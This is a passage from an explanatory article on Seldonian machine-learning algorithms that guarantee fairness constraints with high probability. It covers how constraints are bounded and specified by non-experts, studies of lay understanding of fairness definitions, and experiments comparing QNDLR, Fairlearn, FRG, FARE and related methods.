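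UMass Amherst calls the doubling "a hack" and lists a better method of prediction as an open problem. The published pseudocode is slightly inconsistent about the doubling, since the version for NDLR leaves out the factor of 2 even though its caption describes the prediction as deliberately cautious. Both versions base the predicted margin on the number of held-out records, but the test uses pairs, of which there are at most half as many. With two equal groups, this makes the predicted margin too small by a factor of about 1.4, so after doubling it is only about 1.4 times the real one. These problems affect how often the algorithm refuses to return a model, but they don't affect safety, because the proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm picks its candidate.

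There is no settled rule for dividing the data. NDLR uses 20 percent for candidate selection, and the UMass Amherst code uses 40 percent. Too little candidate data leads to a poor model or a wrong prediction of whether the model will pass the test, while too little held-out data makes the margin too wide for any model to pass.

Candidate selection can also include goals beyond meeting the constraint. With plenty of data, NDLR and QNDLR tend to return lines with a gap only slightly below ε, because a smaller gap makes the line less accurate. For users who want less unfairness than the limit allows, Thomas and colleagues offer a variant, QNDLR(λ), which adds a penalty on unfairness, weighted by λ, to the objective. The user has to choose λ, which can be difficult, and a bad choice can result in a less accurate line or none at all. But the safety test that follows is unchanged, so the chance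 of returning a line with a gap above ε stays at roughly δ or less.

### Constraints that combine several quantities

The pairing trick works because the gap is the average of something that can be measured on each pair. Thomas and colleagues generalize this into an algorithm, of which QNDLR is one case, that accepts any function producing independent measurements whose true average is g. Many constraints can't be measured this way. For example, a common test of fairness in hiring requires that, of two groups, the one with the lower rate of positive decisions have a rate at least 80 percent of the other's. The ratio of two sample rates does not, on average, equal the ratio of the true rates, so there is no simple average to bound.

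The solution is to bound each ingredient separately and then work out the worst combination. Stephen Giguere, one of the framework's authors, proposed this method, and UMass Amherst illustrates it with the constraint

g = | squared error for men − squared error for women | − 1.

Suppose the algorithm estimates from the data that the mean squared error is between 0.9 and 1.3 for men and between 0.7 and 1.0 for women. The men's error minus the women's is then at most 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at least 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1. The absolute value of the difference is between 0 and 0.6, and subtracting 1 puts g between −1 and −0.4. The upper end is below zero, so the model passes.

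Software can do this one operation at a time for any formula built from ordinary arithmetic. If the interval for a denominator includes zero, the result of the division has no finite bound, so the algorithm cannot return a model.

All the intervals must be correct at once, so the algorithm divides the tolerance δ among them. With two ingredients, each interval may fail with probability δ/2, so the chance that either fails is at most δ. If both are correct, the combined interval must contain the true value of g, and the earlier proof still applies.

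This generality makes the bounds wider. Suppose a model gives positive decisions to 45 percent of women and 52 percent of men in the held-out data, a ratio of 0.87. If the intervals are 40 to 50 percent for women and 48 to 56 percent for men, the worst-case ratio is 40 divided by 56, or 0.71. The algorithm returns no model because 0.71 is below the required 0.8, even though the observed ratio is above it.

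Part of this caution is unavoidable, since the true ratio really might be below 0.8. But the method also assumes that every estimated quantity could be at its worst simultaneously, which is less likely than any one of them being so. In the résumé problem, with 400 applicants in each group, separate t-test intervals for the two groups' average errors give a combined margin of about 0.22 on the gap, while pairing the applicants gives 0.14. With separate intervals, the algorithm would need about 2.6 times as much data to reach the smaller margin. A formula that uses the same rate twice has an additional problem, because the calculation allows that rate to take two different values at once. It is therefore better for a designer to express a constraint as a single average when possible.

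### Machine-checked proofs

Yeager and colleagues checked part of this mathematics with HOL4, a program that verifies every step of a proof. They focused on the harder case in which a model makes decisions but the available records come from a different decision rule. The standard approach reweights each past outcome by how much more or less likely the model would have been to make the same decisions. They proved that the average of the reweighted outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the model's performance. They then proved Hoeffding's inequality and combined the two results into a confidence bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

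The whole development is about 10,000 lines long. Verifying Hoeffding's inequality alone took about two person-months, although researchers had already verified it in another proof checker, Coq. The work also extended the theory slightly, to cover mixtures of decisions from a list of options and decisions on a continuous scale. Earlier proofs by hand had covered the two only separately. An insulin dose that varies randomly up to a fixed cap is such a mixture, because it can take any value below the cap and has a nonzero probability of being exactly at the cap.

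Checking the proof revealed no serious errors in the earlier proofs and made their conditions explicit. The new rule must make only decisions that the old rule had some chance of making, and each reweighted outcome must lie within known limits.

This work formally verified "some of the safety components", in the words of UMass Amherst's *AI Safety Research*. The university's toolkit page less accurately describes it as formal verification of the algorithms' safety and fairness guarantees. The theorem concerns a new decision rule that is already fixed, so it doesn't include the step in which an algorithm chooses a candidate from separate data. It also doesn't cover the t-test bound, which can't be proved for every distribution because the example with 50 test cases is a counterexample. Yeager and colleagues left the correctness of the software to future work, so a program could still use too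 small a value for b or split a sorted file without shuffling it.

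## How can a person without statistical training state what is forbidden?

A safety test can only check a constraint function g that someone has specified. In the Seldonian framework, the user specifies g, and that user may understand insulin or hiring well but have no statistical training. Thomas and colleagues therefore make the algorithm's designer responsible for the interface. The designer decides which kinds of g the algorithm will accept and gives the user a way to choose one without knowing its value for any model. The interfaces range from marking bad outcomes, which almost anyone can do, to writing a statistical formula.

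### Marking outcomes as bad

The easiest method applies to algorithms that learn decision rules, such as how much insulin to inject, from records of past decisions. The user scores each record −1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it did not. Thomas and colleagues then define

g(new rule) = (average score under the current rule) − (average score under the new rule).

Suppose a patient's current dosing rule leads to dangerously low blood sugar on 10 percent of days, so its average score is −0.10. A new rule that does so on 12 percent of days averages −0.12. Its g is 0.02, and it violates the constraint. With these scores, g is simply the increase in the rate of harm. The user doesn't have to choose a threshold, because the current rule sets it. (This also means that if the current rule is bad, an equally bad new one complies.)

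Only the recorded days need scores, because the algorithm estimates a new rule's harm by reweighting those days. The user therefore doesn't have to judge any new rule, and a nurse could in principle score the days by hand.

Thomas and colleagues conclude that the user needs no training in statistics and only has to recognize undesirable behavior. That fairly describes the constraint, but for their published algorithm the user must also supply a short list of candidates, each a probability distribution over dosing rules, and the distribution that produced the existing data. A doctor may well have ideas about better doses but would probably need help expressing them in this form.

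If the only scores are −1 and 0, a brief dip in blood sugar also counts as much as a coma. In their own diabetes experiment, Thomas and colleagues used a graded score that penalized dangerously low levels especially heavily. A user who does the same has to decide how many mild episodes are as bad as one severe one, a weighting problem much like choosing λ.

Some harms are easy to recognize but hard to put into a formula. In *Seldonian Toolkit* (2023), the paper that introduced UMass Amherst's software, Hoag, Kostas and colleagues give the example of a chess robot that broke a child's finger. They admit that a non-expert would struggle to write a mathematical expression forbidding this. They say the toolkit should let users forbid it anyway, but don't explain how.

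Anyone watching a recording of the match could mark the injury, but marking outcomes works only if the records contain some injuries. Thomas and colleagues' decision-making algorithm uses t-test bounds, which fail when a harm is missing from the sample. It removes a candidate only if the candidate's bound is worse than the current rule's. With no injuries on record, the bounds are equal, so the algorithm treats every candidate it can evaluate as safe. A user could instead mark near misses, such as a hand within reach of the moving arm. These are more common, but the guarantee would then cover near misses and not injuries.

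### Choosing a ready-made definition

For fairness, the user can choose from definitions that researchers have already written. The toolkit's graphical interface runs in a web browser and offers five common fairness constraints. The user can accept one of them, edit it or build a new one.

Thomas and colleagues describe 13 definitions of fairness and tested five. This is what the five compare when a lender decides on loans for men and women:

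| Definition | What must be similar for men and women |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of applicants who get a loan |
| Disparate impact | The same share, compared as a ratio (usually at least 0.8) |
| Equal opportunity | The share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender rejects |
| Predictive equality | Among applicants who are not creditworthy, the share who get a loan |
| Equalized odds | Both kinds of error: rejecting the creditworthy and approving the others |

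A model can satisfy some of these definitions and violate others. Suppose 60 of 100 male applicants and 40 of 100 female applicants would repay a loan, and a lender's model approves exactly those 100 people. The model makes no errors, so it satisfies equal opportunity, predictive equality and equalized odds. But the approval rates are 60 and 40 percent, so it fails demographic parity if the rates may differ by at most 15 percentage points, and it fails disparate impact because the ratio of the rates is 0.67. To comply, the lender would have to reject some people who would repay or approve some who would not. Statistical training doesn't settle whether that is right, and a lay person who understands that this is the choice is as entitled to an opinion as anyone.

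The user also has to know how the data are coded. *Tutorial D* on the Seldonian ML toolkit's website applies a disparate impact constraint to a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records. The ready-made constraint compares "positive rates", the share of each group for whom the model predicts 1. In this data, 1 means a high credit risk and 0 a low one, so a positive prediction counts against the applicant.

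The constraint forbids different things depending on whether it compares high-risk labels or loan approvals. Suppose a model labels 90 percent of men and 95 percent of women high-risk. The ratio of these rates is about 0.95, which is above the tutorial's minimum of 0.9. If the lender rejects everyone labeled high-risk, 10 percent of men and 5 percent of women get loans, so the ratio of approvals is only 0.5. Demographic parity doesn't have this problem, because a 5-point gap in rejections is also a 5-point gap in approvals. The tutorial warns that its definitions may not be the right ones to use in reality.

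### Building an expression from rates

A user who wants something different can assemble a formula. In 2019, Thomas and colleagues had users type an expression made of rates, numbers and operations such as division. The toolkit's interface replaces typing with blocks that the user drags into place. Hoag and colleagues use demographic parity as their example:

abs((PR | [Male]) − (PR | [Female])) − 0.15 ≤ 0.

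Suppose that a positive prediction means a loan this time, and that the model approves 52 percent of men and 45 percent of women.

1. PR is the positive rate, the share of people whom the model approves.
2. The vertical bar means "among", so (PR | [Male]) is the approval rate among men, 0.52, and (PR | [Female]) is 0.45.
3. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.07.
4. The function abs drops any minus sign. Without it, a model that approved 90 percent of women and no men would have a difference of −0.90 and would pass.
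5. The 0.15 is the threshold ε. Subtracting it gives −0.08.
6. This is below zero, so the model complies.

Everything to the left of the ≤ sign is g. The user then enters δ, which is 0.001 in the paper's example, for 99.9 percent confidence.

The arithmetic is simple, but its consequences are easy to miss. A limit of 15 percentage points is modest when approval rates are around 50 percent and almost meaningless when they are around 10 percent. A lender who approves 15 percent of men and no women satisfies this limit. A minimum ratio of women's approval rate to men's would rule this out, since 0 divided by 15 is 0.

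The name of the other number, δ, could lead users to make a worse mistake. Hoag and colleagues introduce δ as the "required confidence level" and then correctly define it as the acceptable probability of a violation. A user who remembered only the name might enter 0.95 and so accept a 95 percent chance of receiving a model that breaks the constraint.

### Supplying a formula of one's own

The most demanding option is to supply a formula that estimates the unwanted quantity from data. The paired difference in prediction errors from the résumé problem is one example.

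The user's formula has to be an unbiased estimate, meaning that its average over many samples equals the quantity the user has in mind. Many natural choices are biased, and avoiding them takes some statistical training. Suppose a doctor wants to limit the largest overdose that any patient could receive, and supplies a formula for the largest overdose in a sample of 100 patients. That number can never exceed the true maximum and will usually be lower. The algorithm cannot detect the problem. Its guarantee still holds, but for the average of the sample maximum, which is lower than the maximum the doctor wants to limit.

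### What else the user must supply

Besides writing g, the user must choose ε and δ, provide group labels and a representative sample, and have a fallback in case the algorithm returns no model.

A person without statistical training is probably best placed to judge the fallback. A doctor knows whether a patient can safely stay on the current insulin settings, and a hiring manager knows whether people can keep reading the résumés.

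The sample is harder for a non-expert to assess. Someone who works with the data may know things about it that a statistician would miss, for instance that a bank has repayment records only for people it lent to. But recognizing that this makes the sample unrepresentative of all applicants takes statistical knowledge.

Somebody has to create the group labels. The German credit data record sex only in a column that combines it with marital status in five codes, which the tutorial reduces to M and F. If the records contain nothing about a characteristic such as ethnicity, the toolkit can't test a constraint that mentions it.

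The main advantage of the threshold ε over λ is that it has familiar units, but knowing the units isn't enough to choose a value. Thomas and colleagues used limits between 0.15 and 0.35 for four of their five definitions, but only as illustrations, and they expect the real limits to depend on the application. *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025), a study of how lay people assess fairness, describes two conventions that experts use: a ratio of at least 80 percent or a difference of at most 10 percent between groups.

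The tolerance δ is the hardest of these for a lay person to judge, since even specialists have misread it. Most users will presumably copy the usual value, 0.05.

To specify the constraint in Seldonian ML's loan example, the user uploads a prepared file to the interface and pastes in a list of 60 column names, such as "c__account_status_A11". The user then identifies the sensitive columns and the outcome, clicks "Disparate impact", replaces the block for 0.8 with one for 0.9, and enters 0.05 for δ. This only saves a specification. To train a model, the user has to write and run a Python script. If the result is No Solution Found, the tutorial suggests trying different learning rates or more iterations. If that fails, it says that there may be too little data or the constraint may be too strict.

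UMass Amherst describes the toolkit as "a tool for beginners", but according to the toolkit's website, only future releases will allow training without programming. Hoag and colleagues give a more realistic account, in which a developer runs the software and a domain expert writes the constraints or helps the developer write them.

### How well lay people understand fairness definitions

Hoag and colleagues report that six groups of computer science graduate students were using the toolkit on different problems and giving feedback. They don't report a test with doctors, hiring managers or anyone else without technical training, so the evidence on lay users has to come from broader research on fairness definitions.

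The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (Saha, Schumann and colleagues, 2020). The researchers recruited American adults online, explained one definition of fairness to each person as a rule for a decision-maker to follow, and asked nine questions about it. One was whether the rule always allows a hiring manager to make offers only to the most qualified applicants.

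Their first survey had 147 participants and covered only demographic parity, which they considered the simplest definition. The average score was 6.2 out of 9, but guessing on the seven two-answer questions alone would score 3.5 on average. Of the 146 people who described how they answered, 57 admitted relying at least partly on their own ideas of fairness instead of the rule, and those 57 scored much lower than the others.

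In the second survey, Saha and colleagues randomly assigned each of 349 participants to one of four rules. The average score was 53 percent, after the researchers dropped questions that didn't measure understanding consistently. Scores were lowest for the version of equal opportunity that compares how often qualified men and women are denied an offer. They were 11 points lower than for demographic parity after adjusting for education, although only four questions remained for this version. Several people objected that they couldn't see why an employer would reject qualified candidates at all. People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than those who hadn't finished high school.

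Two other results matter more for a system that relies on users to know what they want. In the second survey, people's confidence that they could apply the rule was unrelated to their scores. People who understood a rule better also tended to like it less. In the first survey, people who disagreed with demographic parity scored 7.0 on average, and those who agreed scored 5.5. The same pattern appeared in the second survey, but the correlation was only 0.11. So a user who likes a definition and feels confident about it may not have understood it.

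These participants had a few minutes with an online survey and nothing at stake, so a hospital or bank choosing a real constraint would probably do better. But the participants only had to follow a rule that someone else had chosen and put into words, while a user of the toolkit has to choose among several rules and check a formula.

### Which definitions lay people choose

When lay people choose a definition of fairness, they often want something other than a comparison between two groups. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), 18 people without AI expertise chose among fairness definitions, and no definition or type of definition won general support. Only two backed group fairness, the usual choice in industry and research, which compares whole groups such as men and women. Six chose counterfactual fairness, under which changing a protected characteristic such as sex must not change a person's result.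 Five chose consistency, which requires similar results for similar people.

Neither of these compares group rates, so the demographic-parity blocks can't express them. A Seldonian algorithm could still enforce a version of counterfactual fairness by limiting the share of people whose prediction changes when their recorded sex changes. But the user would have to supply that statistic, so a preference popular with non-experts is among the most demanding for them to specify.

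Luo, Nakao and colleagues went further and let 26 lay people make all the decisions normally left to experts. The study used the same German credit data as the toolkit's tutorial. Working with a researcher and a prototype program, each participant thought aloud while choosing which characteristics mattered for fairness, matching each with a definition and setting a limit. The participants cared about many characteristics that the law doesn't protect and used different definitions for different characteristics. Their limits varied but were stricter than those experts usually set. Some participants preferred to design their own definitions.

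This supports the framework's central idea that users should write their own constraints, because a fixed menu would have frustrated many of these people. But it also suggests that their constraints would be numerous and strict, which makes refusals more likely. A researcher sat with the participants throughout, so the study doesn't show what they could have done with the blocks on their own.

People's preferences also depend on what they believe about the groups. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) surveyed 85 people. Respondents favored models that were equally accurate for each group when the groups performed equally well or when respondents had no information about performance. Their judgments depended on the size of a disparity and what they thought had caused it. A constraint such as demographic parity accounts for the size of the gap but not its cause. Someone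 might therefore accept a formula before learning why two groups differ and reject it afterwards, even though their values haven't changed.

### What happens when people use fairness software

The closest thing to a user test from the Seldonian Toolkit's developers is a study of a different program, Fairkit-learn, which plots the best available compromises between two measures. Johnson and Brun (2022), the second of whom also helped develop the toolkit, had 54 students train and evaluate models with Fairkit-learn and two established packages. The students chose fairer and more accurate models with Fairkit-learn than with the other two. This is encouraging for visual tools, but the students were choosing among finished models, not stating in advance what a model must not do, and they had at least some connection with machine learning.

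Technical training doesn't guarantee careful use either. For *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (2023), Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 30 machine learning practitioners as they worked on medical prediction tasks with either Microsoft's Fairlearn or IBM's AI Fairness 360. Twelve used the software uncritically: six of the ten with no experience of fairness methods, four of the nine with some and two of the eleven with the most. These twelve computed every available measure without asking what it meant, and declared a model satisfactory once certain measures, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values.

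The software did draw the ten newcomers' attention to fairness, which they had hardly thought about before. Afterwards they discussed it and looked for remedies. But learning from other people seems to have improved practitioners' thinking more. All ten practitioners who had discussed fairness with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines chose measures to suit the task. Half of those who had learned about the measures mainly through code looked at all of them without considering what they meant. The interviews can't prove what caused the difference, since people who seek out such discussions may be more thoughtful to begin with.

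A Seldonian guarantee could make the habit of choosing fairness measures arbitrarily more harmful. In an ordinary toolkit, an arbitrary measure produces a number that someone may still question. A Seldonian algorithm uses the same measure to produce a model with a 95 percent confidence level, which a user may take as proof that the model is fair in every sense.

### Comparisons and plain language

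Another approach is to infer people's preferences from their choices. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) describes a method in which a person repeatedly picks the better of two models. Suppose one cancer test misses 5 tumors and raises 40 false alarms, while another misses 2 and raises 100. Someone who prefers the second accepts 60 more false alarms to avoid 3 misses, so to them a miss is at least 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The next pair tests a higher ratio. If each answer halves the range of possible ratios, ten answers shrink it about a thousandfold.

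The person can make comparisons of this kind without seeing a formula. Their answers show how they trade one error against another, which helps to set an objective or a penalty weight, but they don't show how many missed tumors are too many. To find the limit ε, someone has to ask the person what is acceptable, such as whether a gap of 10 points would be tolerable and, if not, whether 5 would be.

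A user could also describe the constraint in ordinary words and have a language model write the formula. The toolkit's expressions are short, and current models can write them easily. But ordinary words rarely pick out a single formula. "Women must not do worse than men when they apply for a loan" could mean demographic parity without the absolute value, which allows women a higher approval rate than men but not a lower one. It could also mean that the lender must not reject creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men. Both translations are correct, but the same lender can satisfy one and violate the other.

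Showing the user the formula and asking whether it is right would be a weak check, because confidence was unrelated to understanding in the larger survey by Saha and colleagues. Asking about specific cases would be better. If the user is content with the lender who approves exactly the 60 men and 40 women who would repay, then they did not mean demographic parity with a limit of 15 points.

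## How well does it enforce fairness in predictions?

Thomas and colleagues tested their fairness algorithms on the records of 43,303 Brazilian university students. Each record contains the student's sex, scores on nine entrance exams, and average grade over the first three semesters (4 is an A and 0 is an F). The task is a real version of the résumé problem, with exam scores replacing the résumé rating and men and women replacing groups A and B.

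### Predicting a grade average

The constraint allowed the average prediction errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05 grade points, with δ set to 0.05. The researchers left out one student at a time, trained each method on all the others, and predicted that student's grade. The table shows the size of the gap between the two groups' average errors.

| Method | Gap |
|---|---|
| Least-squares line | 0.28 |
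| Neural network | 0.27 |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 0.27 |
| Line with a fairness penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Line with a fairness penalty, λ = 1 | 0.04 |
| QNDLR | 0.03 |
| QNDLR with an added penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.03 |
| QNDLR with an added penalty, λ = 1 | 0.01 |

The three methods with no fairness term predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The gap between the two errors was almost the difference between a B and a B-plus. The more flexible models did no better than the straight-line model, which fits the explanation from the résumé problem that minimizing squared error causes the gap.

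QNDLR closes the gap by changing how much each exam counts, without knowing an applicant's sex. The difference between men's and women's average predictions depends only on the exam weights and on how the two groups' average scores differ. QNDLR adjusts the weights until that difference roughly matches the real difference in average grades. This changes nearly everyone's prediction, and Thomas and colleagues warn against concluding that the predictions became more accurate for all students.

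The penalty with λ = 1 also kept the gap within 0.05, so penalties can work. But the user would have had to find that value, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty barely reduced the gap. Thomas and colleagues add that the measured gap of 0.04 is too uncertain to give 95 percent confidence that the true gap is within the limit.

QNDLR returned a line in all 43,303 runs. Any two of the training sets differ by only one student, so the runs were effectively repeats of one experiment and can't show how often the algorithm would fail on fresh data.

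### Five definitions of fairness

The second experiment does measure failure rates. In it, the algorithms predicted whether a student's grade average would be at least 3.0. Thomas and colleagues repeated it for each of the five fairness definitions in the loan example, with δ set to 0.05.

| Definition | What the model must keep similar for men and women | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disparate impact | The share of students predicted to reach 3.0, compared as a ratio | At least 0.8 |
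| Demographic parity | The same share, compared as a difference | At most 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Among students who reach 3.0, the share predicted to fall short | At most 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | Among students who fall short, the share predicted to reach 3.0 | At most 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | Both kinds of error, with the two gaps added together | At most 0.35 |

With these limits, equalized odds is not always the strictest definition, even though it covers both error rates. A model with a gap of 0.3 in one error rate and none in the other satisfies it but violates either equal opportunity or predictive equality. None of the five definitions measures how the predictions later affect the groups.

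Thomas and colleagues ran 250 trials for each size of training set. Each time, they drew a random training set, trained every method on it, and measured fairness on a larger set of other students, which stood in for the population. They tested a Seldonian algorithm that uses Hoeffding's bound and a quasi-Seldonian one that uses the t-test. They compared these with ordinary linear classifiers and with two methods built for fairness, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints.

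Both of the paper's algorithms consistently had failure rates below 5 percent for every definition of fairness. The ordinary classifiers usually violated the constraints at every sample size. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints stayed within the limits in some settings, but each violated at least one definition. On small training sets, they often failed even on definitions they were built for, such as demographic parity for Fairlearn and disparate impact for Fairness Constraints.

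The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms had low failure rates, but they often returned no model when they had little data, which counts as compliance. They consistently returned a model once they had enough data.

### Why the other methods exceed the limit

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) describes the method behind Fairlearn. The method repeatedly trains classifiers, raising the penalty for predictions that widen the gap between groups and lowering it when the gap is small enough. It produces a random mixture of classifiers whose training error is approximately the lowest of any mixture that meets the fairness constraint on the training data.

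The constraint therefore holds in the sample but not necessarily in the population. Suppose a training set contains 500 men and 500 women, and a classifier predicts success for about half of them. Chance typically makes the gap between men and women in the sample differ from the true gap by about 3 percentage points. If the most accurate classifier that satisfies the constraint has a sample gap at the 15-point limit, its true gap will exceed 15 points about half the time, and more often if it was selected from many classifiers.

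More data makes these violations smaller but not much rarer. With 20,000 men and 20,000 women, the difference that typically arises by chance falls to half a point, but a classifier chosen at the limit still exceeds that limit about half the time.

A Seldonian algorithm allows for sampling error by requiring the measured gap to be well below the limit. Agarwal and colleagues instead let the gap in the training data slightly exceed the limit, because a fair classifier may look unfair in an unlucky sample. Their approach makes sense for finding the most accurate fair classifier, but not for avoiding returning an unfair one.

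Because disparate impact is hard to optimize directly, Fairness Constraints instead limits the covariance between a person's sex and the model's predictions, which measures how strongly the two vary together. No simple formula converts a limit on the covariance into a minimum ratio of 0.8, so the user has to guess a setting, much as with λ.

### Is the comparison even-handed?

Thomas and colleagues disclose that they used these methods outside their intended purpose. Fairness Constraints was designed only for disparate impact. The version of Fairlearn they used had code only for demographic parity and equalized odds, so they set it to enforce equalized odds when testing the other three definitions. Equalized odds is a reasonable substitute for equal opportunity and predictive equality, but not for disparate impact, because a perfectly accurate classifier satisfies equalized odds and can still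 violate disparate impact.

The settings may also have put Fairlearn at a disadvantage. Thomas and colleagues describe its tolerance as analogous to ε, but Agarwal and colleagues define it as the allowed difference between one group's rate and the overall rate. With equal numbers of men and women, a tolerance of 0.15 therefore allows a gap of up to 0.3 between them. For the definitions that Fairlearn did not directly support, Thomas and colleagues tried tolerances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. A tolerance of 1 allows any gap, so that version was effectively unconstrained.

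Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E* repeats the experiment with a newer version of Fairlearn that supports more of the fairness definitions. It runs 50 trials per sample size, sets a limit of 0.2 for demographic parity, and, of the Seldonian algorithms, tests only the quasi-Seldonian one. The new Fairlearn models were almost as accurate as possible with nearly any amount of data, which the old ones never were. They still violated the constraints, with high probability at most sample sizes in the case of disparate impact. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed the most data but was the only method that always met the constraints. The toolkit's developers ran this test, so it isn't an independent check. They also used the same three tolerances, so it doesn't show how Fairlearn would do with others.

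A larger problem is that the methods were designed for different goals. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints always return a model, and neither guarantees that the probability of a violation stays below a chosen level. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that Fairlearn has probabilistic bounds on how unfair its classifiers can be, although it doesn't use them to reject a classifier. The failure rate also treats a gap of 15.1 points the same as a gap of 40, which hides the benefit Fairlearn gets from more data.

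A more informative comparison would have given every method the same safety test. For example, an algorithm could train a Fairlearn classifier on part of the data, test it on the rest, and return it only if it passed. That would be a Seldonian algorithm with a different candidate selection step, and Thomas and colleagues suggest building one. Their experiment shows that the safety test prevents violations, but without that comparison it doesn't show that their way of training candidates is better than Fairlearn's.

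### Fairness in every later use

FRG, the method from Luo and colleagues, produces representations, which are lists of numbers that other people use in place of the original records to train their own models. Whoever creates a representation can't know what those models will predict, so FRG requires that, for any yes-or-no prediction made from the representation, the rates of positive predictions for two groups differ by at most ε.

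No algorithm can test every use, so FRG looks for the worst one. Any yes-or-no prediction can be treated as a guess about a person's sex. If a lender approves 60 percent of men and 50 percent of women, a gap of 10 points, then "approved" is a weak guess that the applicant is a man. The model that is best at guessing sex in this sense therefore has the largest possible gap.

FRG finds its candidate representation using 90 percent of the training data. It then trains a separate neural network, called the adversary, to guess people's sex from the representation. FRG uses the other 10 percent for the safety test, which bounds the gap in the adversary's guesses with a t-test.

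The proof assumes the adversary is the best possible, so Luo and colleagues also tried a version without an adversary. This version limits how much information about sex the representation contains, but its bounds were too loose for the method to be practical.

They tested FRG on three data sets:

- *Adult* has census records for about 41,000 Americans. The main task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the groups were men and women.
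- *Health* has about 55,000 patients. The tasks were to predict an index of serious illness and whether a patient was over 50, again with men and women as the groups.
- *Income* has about 195,000 Californians. The main task was to predict income, and the groups were five categories of marital status.

The limits ranged from 4 to 16 points for the first two data sets and from 16 to 48 points for *Income*. Luo and colleagues set δ to 0.1 and trained FRG and six other methods 20 times on different random training sets. FRG violated the limit in at most 10 percent of trials and returned a representation in at least 90 percent. Most of the other methods violated the limit much more often, especially when it was tight or the task was to guess the protected characteristic. Several violated it even on the main task, although the researchers had tuned them to meet it on validation data.

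Twenty trials are too few to confirm a failure rate of at most 10 percent. Even a method with no failures in 20 independent trials could have a true failure rate of almost 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The trials also measured unfairness with trained models, so they can't rule out a more unfair use that those models did not reveal.

### Certificates without an adversary

That risk is well documented. In *FARE* (2022), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues cite several studies in which methods trained against an adversary made representations look fairer than they were. Their method, also called FARE, needs no adversary because it severely restricts the representation. A decision tree sorts people into a limited number of cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation.

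A later model must then treat everyone in a cell alike, so the worst case can be calculated by counting. Suppose three cells contain 50, 30 and 20 percent of the men, and 30, 30 and 40 percent of the women. A model that approves only the first cell has a gap of 20 points, and no other model based on these cells can have a larger one. The true percentages are unknown, so FARE computes exact binomial bounds from the data and combines them into a certificate. With 95 percent confidence, no later model has a gap larger than the certificate.

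In one test on health records, with age as the protected characteristic, a classifier had a measured gap of 26.2 points, against a certified upper limit of 39.1. The researchers trained 24 other models on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. All 24 stayed below the limit, but some came much closer to it than the original classifier. The difference between 26.2 and 39.1 was therefore partly because other models could be more unfair, not just because of statistical caution.

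FARE reports how unfair the worst use of a representation could be and lets the user decide whether that is acceptable, rather than having the user set a limit in advance. A user could turn this into a Seldonian guarantee by choosing ε beforehand and rejecting any representation whose certificate exceeds it. Luo and colleagues found that FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the limits they wanted, so this would often lead to refusals. The other method's bound is tighter but, unlike FARE's, depends on a good adversary.

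*FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022) takes a single trained classifier that scores each person and chooses a separate cut-off for each group. As in the Seldonian framework, the user sets a limit, here on the gap in equal opportunity, and a tolerance δ. The bound makes no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. With a limit of 10 percentage points and δ at 0.05, FaiREE needs only 36 qualified people from each group.

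The number is so small because a useless classifier can satisfy the constraint. If each group's cut-off equals the highest score among its 36 qualified people, the classifier will approve almost nobody in either group, so the gap will probably be tiny. A useful classifier needs more data. The theorem behind this number also applies to each pair of cut-offs separately, but FaiREE uses the same data to pick the most accurate pair, and choosing among many acceptable pairs can raise the chance of a violation. FaiREE also requires the user to know each new applicant's group and treat the groups differently, whereas QNDLR does not.

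Other papers offer different kinds of guarantees. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) proves that violations shrink towards zero as the sample grows. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) gives a high-probability bound but only proves that suitable constants exist, so a user can't calculate the bound for a particular data set. *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2022) bounds an existing model's average loss in a hypothetical population where outcomes are equally common in every group and which is sufficiently similar to the population that supplied the training data. If no such population exists, there is no certificate.

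### What fairness cost in accuracy

Some of the accuracy loss comes from the constraint itself, and no algorithm can avoid that part. The rest comes from the safety margin, which shrinks as the data grow. In the résumé problem, limiting the gap to 0.1 raises the lowest possible mean squared error from 0.67 to 0.91. With 10,000 applicants, QNDLR's safety margin raises the error further, to about 0.99, so the constraint accounts for about three quarters of the total loss.

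The student data show a similar pattern. When QNDLR predicted grade averages from all 43,303 records, its mean squared error was only slightly higher than that of the unconstrained methods. In the classification experiment, the Seldonian algorithms lost more accuracy when data were scarce, but with enough data they were about as accurate as the best alternatives, many of which were unfair.

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, FRG usually predicted best among the methods that reliably met the fairness limits. Some less reliable methods matched or beat its balance of accuracy and fairness on *Health* and *Income*. On *Adult*, lowering the required confidence by raising δ from 0.01 to 0.15 improved predictions only slightly, and only when the limit was loose.

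A tight limit reduced accuracy much more. Luo and colleagues also ran FRG on *Adult* with a limit of 3.5 points and δ at 0.01. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. FRG has a setting that makes candidate selection more cautious. At low values of this setting, FRG never returned a representation. At moderate values, it returned one in at least 90 percent of trials, with an AUC of 0.59. At high values, it always returned one, but the AUC was 0.50. Those representations met the constraint because they contained nothing useful for predicting income, so a high solution rate is not enough to show that an algorithm works.

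In the main experiments, classifiers trained on FARE's restricted representation were at most 1.5 percentage points less accurate than a classifier trained on the original data. Jovanović and colleagues found that this loss didn't depend on the size of the data set, because sorting people into cells discards information however many people there are.

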